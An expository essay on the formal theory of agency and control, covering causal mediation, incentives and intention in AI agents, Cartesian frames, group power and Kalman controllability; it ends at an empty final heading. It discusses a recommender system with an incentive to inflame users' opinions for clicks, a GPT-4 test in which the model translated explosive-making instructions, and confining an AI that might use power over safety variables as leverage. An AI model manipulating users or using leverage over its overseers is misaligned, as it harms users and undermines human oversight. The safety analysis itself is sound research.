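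Direct and indirect effects can also oppose each other. In an example that Pearl takes from Germund Hesslow, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which increase the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects balanced, the pill would not change the overall rate of thrombosis, even though it raised the risk directly and lowered it by preventing pregnancies. Similarly, an agent with almost no total effect on an outcome may still influence it considerably by each of two routes.

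### What the natural effects are for

A controlled effect is the effect an action would have if someone fixed the mediator, for example by watering every plant. Natural effects help people decide *how* to act. In one of Pearl's examples, a company wants to know whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The value of the decision without the competitor's reaction is a natural direct effect, like that of opening the vent with the transmitter unplugged. If the company hasn't made the decision but convinces the competitor that it has, the result is a natural indirect effect.

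American discrimination law uses nearly the same definition. In a 1996 case that Pearl quotes, the court asked whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race and everything else the same. An applicant's race may affect their qualifications through the schools they went to, but the employer isn't on trial for that effect.

Natural effects have the drawback that they depend on what the mediator *would* have been. We can't send the gardener a message and also see whether he would have watered without one that day. For the same reason, an ordinary randomized experiment can't generally measure the average natural direct effect without further assumptions. The greenhouse calculation assumes that nothing else affects both the watering and the plants' survival. If hot afternoons killed plants and also led the gardener to water, this confounding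 would make the formulas give wrong answers.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention in practice. In the greenhouse, someone could unplug the transmitter, but it is much less clear how anyone could remove the effect of a manager's decision on her staff's morale.

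### When the mediator is a person

Replacing the gardener with a faulty sprinkler that came on with probability 0.8 after a signal and 0.2 without one would give the same four effects. Still, people usually treat acting through a person as different from acting through a machine.

People exercise what the psychologist Albert Bandura called *proxy agency* when they get what they want by having others act for them. Children do this through their parents, and citizens through the officials they elect. Bandura distinguished it from personal agency, where people act for themselves, and from collective agency, where they act together. Acting through a proxy can extend people's efficacy well beyond their own skill and resources, but it also makes them dependent on the proxy's competence and goodwill.

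That dependence can change the size of the effects. Suppose the controller sends its message every day, even when the soil is plainly wet. The gardener notices, and soon he waters after only 30% of messages. The natural direct effect is still 0.14, because it never depended on the messages. The natural indirect effect falls from 0.18 to 0.03, and the total effect from 0.44 to 0.19. A sprinkler can wear out too, but it won't stop working because the signals are unnecessary. When a mediator can judge the agent, the mediator's past responses are a weaker guide to what the agent will be able to do later, especially if the agent changes its requests.

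In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the chain of causation between what the first person did and the harm. In one of their examples, someone drops a lighted cigarette in the bracken. The flames are about to go out when another person, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They held that the second person's act, not the first's, caused the forest fire.

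The first person did influence the outcome, though, in the sense that the forest would still be standing if the cigarette had gone into an ashtray. The rule therefore can't be about influence and is better understood as a rule about whom to hold responsible. There is a good case for such a rule. If other people's free choices counted as part of what we do, a shopkeeper who sold a kitchen knife would have done whatever the customer later did with it.

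But the rule gives less protection to an agent that influences the other person's choice. Suppose the controller tells the gardener that the soil is dry when it isn't. He waters freely but is misinformed, so by Hart and Honoré's conditions the causal chain doesn't break. If the controller threatens to report him, he is informed but hardly free. Persuasion is harder to classify. A message that gives the gardener true reasons leaves him free and informed, but it may be the only reason he acted, and Hart and Honoré treated inducing someone to act as a separate relation from ordinary causing. Some messages also fall between honest advice and a lie, because every statement in them is true but the selection is misleading. All of these messages could raise the probability of watering by the same 0.6, so the size of the indirect effect doesn't show how far the choice was the gardener's own. To judge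 that, we have to know what he knew and whether he could have refused.

### Effects used as means

Suppose the gardener waters the plants from a tank he shares with a neighbour, and the tank runs dry if and only if he waters. The controller is designed to maximize the chance that the plants survive. Its message leads to the watering, which empties the tank. Both are indirect effects through the gardener, but the watering is a means to the controller's objective, while the empty tank is a by-product because the controller's success doesn't depend on it.

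Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, formalize this difference. They use a *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal graph that also marks the agent's decision *D* and its utility *U*, the quantity that the agent's policy is meant to maximize. An optimal policy is one that gives the highest expected utility. They then ask whether the agent's decision would matter if it could affect a variable *X* separately from everything else it affects:

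There is an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*].

*X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have if the agent had chosen decision *d*. *U*(*X*(*d*)) is the utility if *X* had that value but the agent's actual decision still affected utility by every route other than *X*.

In the greenhouse, the optimal policy is to act, which gives a utility of 0.80. Let *d* be "do neither". If the watering happened as it would under *d*, with the vent still open, the utility would be 0.50 instead of 0.80, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the watering. If the tank were as full as it would be under *d*, and the watering went ahead as before, the plants would do just as well, so there is no such incentive on the tank. Everitt and colleagues point out that their condition corresponds to a natural indirect effect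 from the decision to the utility through *X*. For the watering, this effect is the loss of 0.30 we found by taking the message away.

Often the numbers aren't known, but the graph may be enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through *X*:

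*D* → … → *X* → … → *U*.

The watering is on such a path, but the tank is not, because the path from the decision to the tank ends there. The weather affects survival, and the controller would do better if it could choose the weather, but no path leads from its decision to the weather. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable like this has *value of control* but no instrumental control incentive. If the path is missing, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If the path is present, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not.

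Everitt and colleagues' main example is a recommender system that picks posts for a user. The designers want it to suit the user's interests without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. If its utility is the number of clicks, posts can affect utility both by being clicked on and by changing the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions.

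Some invented click rates show how this could happen:

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions inflamed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild posts | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Angry posts | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Mild posts don't change the user's opinions, while angry posts inflame them. The system gets a click rate of 0.50 from mild posts and 0.70 from angry ones, so it chooses the angry ones. If the user read the angry posts but kept their old opinions, the rate would be 0.45. The difference between 0.70 and 0.45 shows that the changed opinions are a means to clicks.

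Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path from the user's later opinions to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence those opinions. In the example, the model predicts 0.50 for mild posts and 0.45 for angry ones, so the system chooses the mild posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, which makes it look for posts that the user would like.

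The proposal works only if the model predicts whether the *original* user would click. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. A model trained on users who had already read a week of angry posts would predict a value closer to 0.70 for the next one, and the system would again choose angry posts.

Even with a perfect model, the redesign removes only the reward for changing opinions. Suppose the original user would click on angry posts at a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.45. The system then chooses angry posts because they suit the user's current preferences. The posts still inflame the user's opinions as much as before, but now as a by-product.

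The graphical test also does not measure the size of an incentive, so a variable that accounts for a quarter of all clicks looks the same as one that accounts for a thousandth. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the test requires knowing the causal graph, which is difficult to draw when the causal relationships themselves change. They think the graph is less of a problem when designers analyse their own system, because many of the arrows follow from how they built it.

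### What an agent intends

Instrumental control incentives describe what optimal policies would gain from a variable in a given set-up. They don't say why a particular agent acted as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention for that purpose. Their first version is:

An agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* when some alternative *a*′ would serve the agent equally well if *o* were also certain to follow from *a*′.

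In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

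This version fails when an agent has several reasons, none of which is enough on its own. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. They therefore allow a *set* of outcomes to be the reason, as long as no smaller part of it would be enough. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

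The greenhouse example has the same structure. Guaranteeing the watering that follows from the message would raise the value of doing nothing from 0.36 to 0.54, and guaranteeing the cooling from the open vent would raise it to 0.50. Only guaranteeing both raises it to the 0.80 that the controller gets by acting, so by this definition the controller intends both. It does not intend the empty tank, because guaranteeing that as well is not needed to reach 0.80.

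When chance affects what happens, an outcome counts as intended only in the circumstances where it provides the agent's reason for acting. The controller therefore does not intentionally cause the watering on days when the gardener would have watered without any message.

The full definition compares the agent's policy *π* with some alternative policy *π*′ that it could have followed:

E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π*′, with the intended outcomes fixed as they would be under *π*],

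where no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues read these quantities from the agent's own model of the world. The nephew who runs over a pedestrian without realizing that it is his uncle therefore doesn't intentionally kill him. They prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive: the outcome must lie on a path from the decision to the utility.

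Because an AI system's model of the world is hard to inspect, they also offer a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome by some other means and sees whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program has to reach a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one trained program, it kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change its route.

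The test was less reliable when Ward and colleagues applied it to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because it stopped once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have let the model recognize what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The test works only if the intervention does nothing except guarantee an outcome, and in either case the added sentence did more than that.

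### Harmful by-products

Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, and many people would blame him almost as much as if he had wanted to destroy it. The law has a wider notion, *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from Hal Ashton, a person puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft. The passengers' deaths don't help the plan, but the bomber indirectly intends them. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent, and Everitt and colleagues likewise exclude side effects from instrumental control incentives.

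Incentive and intention leave out side effects, which is the most serious omission for someone trying to find out what an agent may do to the world. The controller raises the probability that the neighbour's tank runs dry from 0.2 to 0.8. This effect of 0.6 is larger than its effect of 0.44 on the survival of the plants, but the controller has no incentive to affect the tank and no intention to empty it. The total effect includes such harms because it doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, but someone has to think of measuring the tank.

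Adding the harm to the objective helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the designers subtract 0.5 from the controller's utility whenever the tank runs dry. Acting is worth 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and doing nothing is worth 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, so the controller still acts. The controller now has an instrumental control incentive on the tank, since it would do better if the tank stayed full, but the neighbour is short of water just as often as before. With a penalty of 1, acting is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth 0.16, so the controller leaves both the vent and the gardener alone.

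## What an agent can ensure, prevent and observe

When the greenhouse controller opens the vent and messages the gardener, it raises a plant's chance of survival by 0.44. That figure is an average over circumstances and does not guarantee that any particular plant will survive. To find out what an agent can guarantee, we have to check whether a single choice succeeds in every circumstance.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) represents an agent's situation as a table. Each row is a choice the agent could make, each column is a way the environment could be, and each entry is the possible world that results from the two. Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of rows, *E* is the set of columns, and *a* · *e* is the world in row *a* and column *e*. The environment is everything except the agent's choice, so it includes other people's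 decisions.

Game theorists use similar tables filled with payoffs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of Garrabrant's posts on the theory, leaves payoffs out because the theory concerns what an agent could do, not what it wants or will do.

An outcome *S* is a set of worlds, as before. The agent can *ensure* *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*, and can *prevent* *S* if some row lies entirely outside it. It can *control* *S* if it can do both:

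- Ensure = {*S* ⊆ *W* : ∃*a* ∈ *A*, ∀*e* ∈ *E*, *a* · *e* ∈ *S*}
- Prevent = {*S* ⊆ *W* : ∃*a* ∈ *A*, ∀*e* ∈ *E*, *a* · *e* ∉ *S*}
- Ctrl = Ensure ∩ Prevent

An agent that can ensure *S* can also ensure any set that contains *S*. For example, someone who can ensure they carry an umbrella can also ensure they carry an umbrella or a hat.

Garrabrant defines observation by what the agent can make its choices depend on. Take any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁. Another row *a* carries out the policy "as *a*₀ if *S*, otherwise as *a*₁" if, for every column *e*:

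- when *a* · *e* ∈ *S*, *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*;
- when *a* · *e* ∉ *S*, *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

The agent can *observe* *S* if *A* contains such a row for every choice of *a*₀ and *a*₁. Here "event" is a more natural name for *S* than "outcome", but formally both are sets of worlds.

### An umbrella in three versions

Garrabrant's main example is an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. The four possible worlds are *ur* (umbrella, rain), *us* (umbrella, sun), *nr* (no umbrella, rain) and *ns* (no umbrella, sun).

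| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

The agent can ensure seven outcomes. Two are {*ur*, *us*}, carrying an umbrella, and {*nr*, *ns*}, not carrying one. The other five are larger sets that contain at least one of these. The agent can control only the first two.

This agent can observe only two events, the empty set and *W*. Every agent can observe these, because the first never happens and the second always does, so a policy that depends on either is the same as one of the rows it is built from. This agent can't observe rain, {*ur*, *nr*}. To carry the umbrella if it rains and leave it at home otherwise, it would need a row with the entries *ur* and *ns*, and the table has no such row.

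In the second version, the agent sees whether it is raining before choosing. This adds two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

- Controllable: {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, {*ur*, *ns*}, {*nr*, *us*}.
- Observable: the empty set, {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*}, *W*.

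The agent can now control whether its umbrella matches the weather, {*ur*, *ns*}. Without looking outside, it could neither ensure nor prevent a match, because whether it always or never carries the umbrella, either choice matches in one kind of weather and not the other. If it can look, it can ensure a match by choosing the third row or prevent one by choosing the fourth. The thermometer likewise lets the greenhouse controller control whether the house stays in range.

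There are four rows because the agent now makes two separate decisions, one for rain and one for sun, with two options in each. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in the series, proves that an agent that can observe *S* always splits in this way into two agents, one promised that the world will be in *S* and the other promised that it won't be.

In the third version, a meteor may strike before the agent is born, and then the question of the umbrella never arises.

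| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| Umbrella only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

- Controllable: nothing.
- Observable: rain, {*ur*, *nr*}; sun, {*us*, *ns*}; the meteor, {*m*}; any union of these, up to *W*; and the empty set. That makes eight events.

Every row now contains *m*, so the agent can't prevent any outcome that includes *m* and can't ensure any outcome that excludes *m*. The agent can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, the outcome that it carries an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. It can also prevent {*ur*, *us*} by never carrying an umbrella.

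We can recover the agent's control by stating an assumption. Another paper called *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines an operation, *assume*, that deletes columns. If we assume that no meteor strikes, we get the second table back, with its four controllable outcomes. Most everyday claims of control depend on a similar assumption. For example, a driver who says that she controls her car is assuming that no tree will fall on it.

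Garrabrant also compares agents, counting one as at least as strong as another if there is a *morphism* from the second agent's table to the first's. A morphism maps each of the weaker agent's rows to one of the stronger agent's rows, and each of the stronger agent's columns to one of the weaker agent's columns, so that the corresponding entries agree. The stronger agent can then ensure everything the weaker one can.

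The agent that sees the rain and faces no meteor is stronger than the other two by this test, but neither of those two is at least as strong as the other. Of those two, only the agent that can't see the rain can ensure that it carries an umbrella, and only the agent that faces the meteor can ensure that either the umbrella matches the weather or the meteor strikes.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

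In the second table, the agent controls whether it carries the umbrella and observes whether it rains, but there is no set of worlds that it both controls and observes. Garrabrant proves that there is no such set in any frame with at least one column.

The proof first shows that if *S* is observable, every column lies either entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. Suppose instead that some column *e* has *a*₀ · *e* inside *S* and *a*₁ · *e* outside it. Since *S* is observable, some row *a* carries out the policy "as *a*₁ if *S*, otherwise as *a*₀". This leads to a contradiction in both possible cases. If *a* · *e* is in *S*, it must equal *a*₁ · *e*, which is outside *S*. If *a* · *e* is outside *S*, it must equal *a*₀ · *e*, which is inside *S*.

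If *S* is controllable, one row lies entirely inside *S* and another lies entirely outside it. Every column therefore has an entry inside *S* and an entry outside, so *S* is not observable.

A similar argument shows that anything both ensurable and observable is inevitable. If *S* is ensurable, some row lies entirely inside it, so every column has at least one entry in *S*. If *S* is also observable, every column must then lie entirely inside *S*, so *S* comes about whatever the agent and the environment do.

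The policy that causes the contradiction amounts to "carry the umbrella if I don't carry it, and leave it if I do", which no agent could follow, however much they could observe.

The theorem may still seem to conflict with experience, since people often see things that they control. Someone can leave an umbrella in the hall on Monday and notice it there on Tuesday. But if a frame covers both days, its observable events are only those that the agent can take into account when it first acts, and on Monday morning the agent can't take into account where it is going to leave the umbrella. In a separate frame for Tuesday, Monday's choice belongs to the environment, and the agent can observe it. Garrabrant takes the theorem as a hint of an order in time, in which the facts an agent observes come before the facts it controls. (Control engineers use the words "controllable" and "observable" differently,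 and a system can be both in their sense.)

### All-powerful and powerless agents

The definitions give odd results for extreme agents. Suppose a bystander has no decision to make, so that the table has one row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only option | *ur* | *us* | *nr* | *ns* |

The bystander controls none of the sixteen sets of worlds but can observe all of them, even when blindfolded. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives an agent with four rows and one column, which chooses the weather as well as the umbrella. This agent controls fourteen of the sets and can observe only the other two, the empty set and *W*. These results are the reverse of what one might expect for a powerless agent and an all-powerful one.

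*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses "observe" to mean "make choices depend on". An agent with only one option can follow every conditional policy, because each one amounts to taking that option whether or not it rains. An agent that chooses the weather cannot follow the policy "make it sunny if it is rainy, and rainy if it is sunny".

The reply makes the results consistent, but it also means that we can't reliably infer what an agent knows from a list of observable events. The meteor also counts as observable, although the agent doesn't exist when it strikes, because all the rows agree in that column and there is nothing to adjust. We can learn about an agent's powers from an observable event only if the rows differ in at least one column inside the event and at least one outside it. Rain in the second table meets this condition, but the meteor and everything the bystander "observes"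 do not.

Gaining options, which adds rows to the table, can make an event unobservable, but it never takes away anything that an agent can ensure. Suppose that the umbrella is chained to the agent's wrist, so that "umbrella" is the only row. Rain is then trivially observable. If someone cuts the chain but the agent still can't see outside, the first table applies again, and rain is not observable.

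Observability also depends on how much detail the worlds include, as Garrabrant notes. Suppose the worlds in the second table also record whether the agent looked out of the window, which it does only when it follows one of the two conditional policies. Carrying an umbrella in the rain after looking and carrying one without looking are now different worlds. Rain is no longer observable, because no row exactly matches "umbrella" in the rain and "no umbrella" in the sun, even though the agent's eyesight and options haven't changed. A classification should therefore leave out of the worlds any trace of how the agent reached its decision, unless that trace matters.

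### One choice for every circumstance, or an answer to each

Game theorists study guarantees of this kind with *effectivity functions*, which list the sets of outcomes within the power of each player or group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), Moulin and Peleg (1982) introduced them to study voting in committees. "Within the power of" has two standard meanings, which differ in the order of "every" and "some":

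- An agent is *α-effective* for *S* if ∃*a* ∀*e*: *a* · *e* ∈ *S*. One choice succeeds against every response.
- An agent is *β-effective* for *S* if ∀*e* ∃*a*: *a* · *e* ∈ *S*. For every response, some choice succeeds.

The same two orders distinguished knowing how to open a safe from merely having some combination that would open it. Alpha-effectivity is the ability to ensure *S*, and requires a row entirely inside *S*. Beta-effectivity requires only that no column lies entirely outside *S*, which means the environment can't prevent *S*.

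The umbrella carrier who can't see the rain is β-effective for matching the weather, because each kind of weather has a choice that matches it. But the carrier is not α-effective, because no single choice matches both kinds of weather.

This gap closes if the agent can observe the other player's move before choosing its own. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) represents a player who moves second, after seeing the other's move, by treating each of that player's strategies as a *function* from the other's moves to its own. With two kinds of weather and two options, there are 2² = 4 such functions, which are the four rows of the second umbrella table. If an agent is β-effective for *S*, it has a successful answer to every column. Those answers form one function, and once the agent can see which column it is in, that function is a row that ensures *S*.

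If an agent is β-effective for an outcome without observing anything, it can therefore ensure that outcome once it can see everything relevant. Observation does not help it ensure *S* if the environment can already prevent *S*. For example, even a perfect forecast would not help the umbrella carrier ensure sunshine.

*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) proves that a two-player game form is *determined* if and only if, for each set of outcomes, either player 1 can enforce it or player 2 can enforce its complement. In a determined game, a player who is β-effective for *S* can therefore also ensure *S*.

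In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The game is not determined, because neither player can ensure that the coins match or that they differ. A player who saw the other's coin first could ensure either outcome.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, uses this game as one of four examples that cover every combination of ensuring and preventing:

| | Can prevent it | Cannot prevent it |
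|---|---|---|
| **Can ensure it** | A dictator deciding an issue alone | One of several monitors, each able to trigger an emergency shutdown |
| **Cannot ensure it** | A member of a board that can pass a motion only unanimously | A player in matching pennies, trying for a match |

The monitor can shut the system down but can't stop another monitor from doing so. The board member can block a motion but can't carry one alone. The pennies player can neither ensure nor prevent an outcome. Wang calls this *full inability* and argues that logicians who study only whether an agent can ensure an outcome confuse it with the board member's position. Neither the board member nor the pennies player can ensure what they want, but the rest of the board has to negotiate with the board member, who can block their motions.

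### What groups can ensure

Suppose that three voters, Ann, Bea and Cal, decide a motion by majority. Ann's table has two rows and a column for each way the other two might vote:

| | Both yes | Bea yes, Cal no | Bea no, Cal yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann yes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ann no | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Each row contains both results, so Ann can neither ensure nor prevent the motion's passing, and the same is true of Bea and Cal.

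To extend ensuring to groups, we treat the group as one agent whose rows are its members' joint choices. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, builds a logic on this idea, in which a group is α-effective for a set of outcomes if its members can together guarantee an outcome in the set. The table for Ann and Bea is:

| | Cal yes | Cal no |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Passes | Passes |
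| Ann yes, Bea no | Passes | Fails |
| Ann no, Bea yes | Passes | Fails |
| Both no | Fails | Fails |

The first row ensures that the motion passes and the last row prevents it, so Ann and Bea together control the result, as would any other pair. The two tables contain the same eight entries and differ only in that Bea has moved from the environment to the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the reverse move *externalizing*. It gives the point of view of one team member, for whom the rest of the team is part of the environment.

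Wang proves that if a group controls an outcome, nobody outside it can ensure or prevent that outcome. Otherwise, the group and the outsiders could guarantee contradictory results. The converse is false. In matching pennies, neither player can ensure or prevent a match, so one player's inability to do so doesn't give the other control.

A group's power can't be worked out by adding up its members' separate powers. Under *superadditivity*, a standard condition on effectivity functions, if one group can ensure *X* and another group with no members in common can ensure *Y*, the two together can ensure both. They may also be able to ensure more than that. For example, neither Ann nor Bea can ensure anything about the motion alone, but together they can decide it.

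The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. No country could pass or block a proposal alone, but the three largest together had exactly twelve votes and could do either.

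The encyclopedia's model treats every group with fewer than twelve votes as unable to rule anything out, which overlooks blocking. France and Belgium had six votes between them, but if both voted no, the other four countries could reach only eleven. Like Wang's board member, the pair could therefore prevent a proposal from passing but could not ensure that it passed.

Luxembourg made no difference to the Commission's proposals. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their total could never be eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Both Luxembourg and France fall under Wang's full inability when they act alone, but France could change the result by changing its vote, if the others had split in the right way, whereas Luxembourg never could. Wang accepts that full inability doesn't make an agent irrelevant in this stronger sense. (For proposals that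 didn't come from the Commission, the twelve votes also had to come from at least four states. Luxembourg could then supply the fourth state.)

A group's ability to ensure an outcome also doesn't imply that its members will cooperate. If Ann wants the motion to pass and Bea wants it to fail, they will probably vote against each other, and Cal will decide the result. Any two voters control the result in the sense that they can settle it by voting the same way, even if they have not agreed to do so.

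### Probability, knowledge and free choice

An agent either can ensure an outcome or can't, however likely it can make that outcome. If the meteor has a one-in-a-million chance of striking, the agent in the third umbrella table can match its umbrella to the weather with probability 0.999999, but it still controls nothing. Two agents that can't ensure an outcome may also differ greatly in how much they influence it. Suppose Bea and Cal each vote yes with probability 1/2, independently. Ann's voting yes rather than no then raises the probability that the motion passes from 0.25 to 0.75. In a committee of 101 where the other 100 members vote as Bea and Cal do, one member's vote changes that probability by only about 0.08. Neither Ann nor the member of the larger committee can ensure or prevent anything.

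Wang suggests that engineers who confine an AI system should make it fully unable to determine critical safety variables. Showing that the system can't force a breach would not be enough, because a system that could guarantee there was no breach might use that power as leverage. But a system that could raise the probability of a breach from 1% to 99% would still meet this criterion, because it could neither ensure a breach nor prevent one.

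Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments among the things still to add to the theory. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) takes a step in that direction with *manageability*, which replaces the guarantee with a required level of certainty, θ, about how the other agents behave. If Bea and Cal each independently voted yes with probability 0.9, Ann could pass the motion with probability 0.99 by voting yes, enough to meet a threshold of 0.95. Manageability still only separates outcomes that meet the threshold from those that don't, so comparing amounts of influence requires a graded measure.

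To ensure an outcome, an agent must also be able to bring it about however others respond. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* points out that this kind of worst-case analysis counts even responses that the other players would never rationally choose. For example, a customer with money can't ensure that she gets a sandwich, because the shopkeeper could refuse to sell her one. This caution is useful to a security engineer, since an attacker may look for the unlikely response that the engineer left out, but it is excessive for predicting whether the customer will get her sandwich.

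An agent that can ensure an outcome need not know which row ensures it. The visitor with one try at the locked safe can ensure that it opens if the table's only column is the actual combination, but not if the table has a column for every combination he can't rule out. The mathematics doesn't determine which table to use. Even when a table has a column for every possibility the agent can't rule out, the agent may fail to find a row that ensures the outcome because there are too many rows to check.

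The definitions also assume that the agent can freely choose any row. Whoever draws a table for Larry has to decide beforehand whether he is able to take a red candy, because the theory takes the list of options as given and can't be used to check it.

A related assumption is that every row can occur with every column. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies a version of this in the standard models of group power, which assume that if two separate groups each have an available action, they can perform both actions together. This fails when two people can each sit in the last empty chair, because they can't both sit in it. The paper drops this assumption, along with the assumptions that every group always has an available joint action and that everyone's actions together determine a single outcome.

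The choice of row and the state of the environment may also be connected even when nobody is in anyone's way. Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem to introduce their tables. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take a second box as well, and a predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone:

| | Money in the opaque box | No money in it |
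|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | Gets that money | Gets nothing |
| Take both boxes | Gets both sums | Gets the smaller sum |

According to the table, the agent can't control whether the opaque box contains money, because that depends only on the column. But if the predictor is never wrong, two of the four entries never occur, and everyone who takes the opaque box alone finds money in it. We can't delete those two entries, because a Cartesian frame must have a world for every pair of row and column. To keep them, we have to say what would happen if the predictor were wrong, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent facing a perfect predictor should give those outcomes any weight.

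## Steering a system over time

A Cartesian frame packs everything an agent does into the choice of one row, even if the agent acts many times. Control engineers follow a system step by step instead, and ask where a series of small pushes can take it. Their standard definitions go back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman. In 1960 Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the *state* of a system as the smallest collection of numbers we must know at one time to predict its later behaviour. A linear system with state *x* follows two equations:

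*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*)

Here *u* is the input the agent chooses, and *y* is the output its sensors read. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes on its own, *B* which parts of the state the input affects, and *C* which parts the sensors measure.

Take a greenhouse with a heater that acts on the air only and can also cool it. Let *a* and *s* be the temperatures of the air and the soil, in degrees above a target. At each step the air keeps 0.9 of its temperature and takes 0.1 from the soil, while the soil takes 0.2 from the air and keeps 0.8:

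*a*(*t*+1) = 0.9*a*(*t*) + 0.1*s*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

*s*(*t*+1) = 0.2*a*(*t*) + 0.8*s*(*t*)

One unit of input warms the air by one degree. The numbers are again invented.

### Reaching the soil through the air

Kalman called a system *completely controllable* if, from every state, some series of inputs brings it to zero in a finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes a wider definition from him, under which inputs can take the system from any state to any other. The two definitions are equivalent for the greenhouse and for any linear system with an invertible matrix *A*.

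To test for controllability, we look at where each input ends up. The last input moves the state in the direction *B*. The one before it has had a step to spread, so it moves the state in the direction *AB*, and the one before that in the direction *A*²*B*. With *n* numbers in the state, the system is controllable if and only if the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *n*, which means that its columns include *n* independent directions. Earlier inputs add no new directions, so a controllable system never needs more than *n* steps, provided the inputs can be as large as we like.

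In the greenhouse, *B* = (1, 0) and *AB* = (0.9, 0.2). These directions are independent, so the heater can steer both temperatures even though it directly affects only one of them. If insulation removes the 0.2 link, *AB* becomes (0.9, 0), which points the same way as *B*, and the heater has no effect on the soil, however long it runs.

Suppose both temperatures start at zero and we want the soil at 1 and the air at 0 after two steps. After the first input, the air is at *u*(0) and the soil is still at zero. After the second, the soil is at 0.2*u*(0) and the air is at 0.9*u*(0) + *u*(1). So *u*(0) must be 5 and *u*(1) must be −4.5. The heater warms the air by five degrees, some of that heat passes into the soil, and the heater then cools the air back to zero.

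The heater can reach this state but can't hold it. With the air at 0, the soil falls to 0.8 at the next step whatever the heater does. The heater can hold only states in which the air and soil are equally warm. Controllability means that the agent can get the system to a state at some moment, which is less than most people mean by control.

### In principle and in practice

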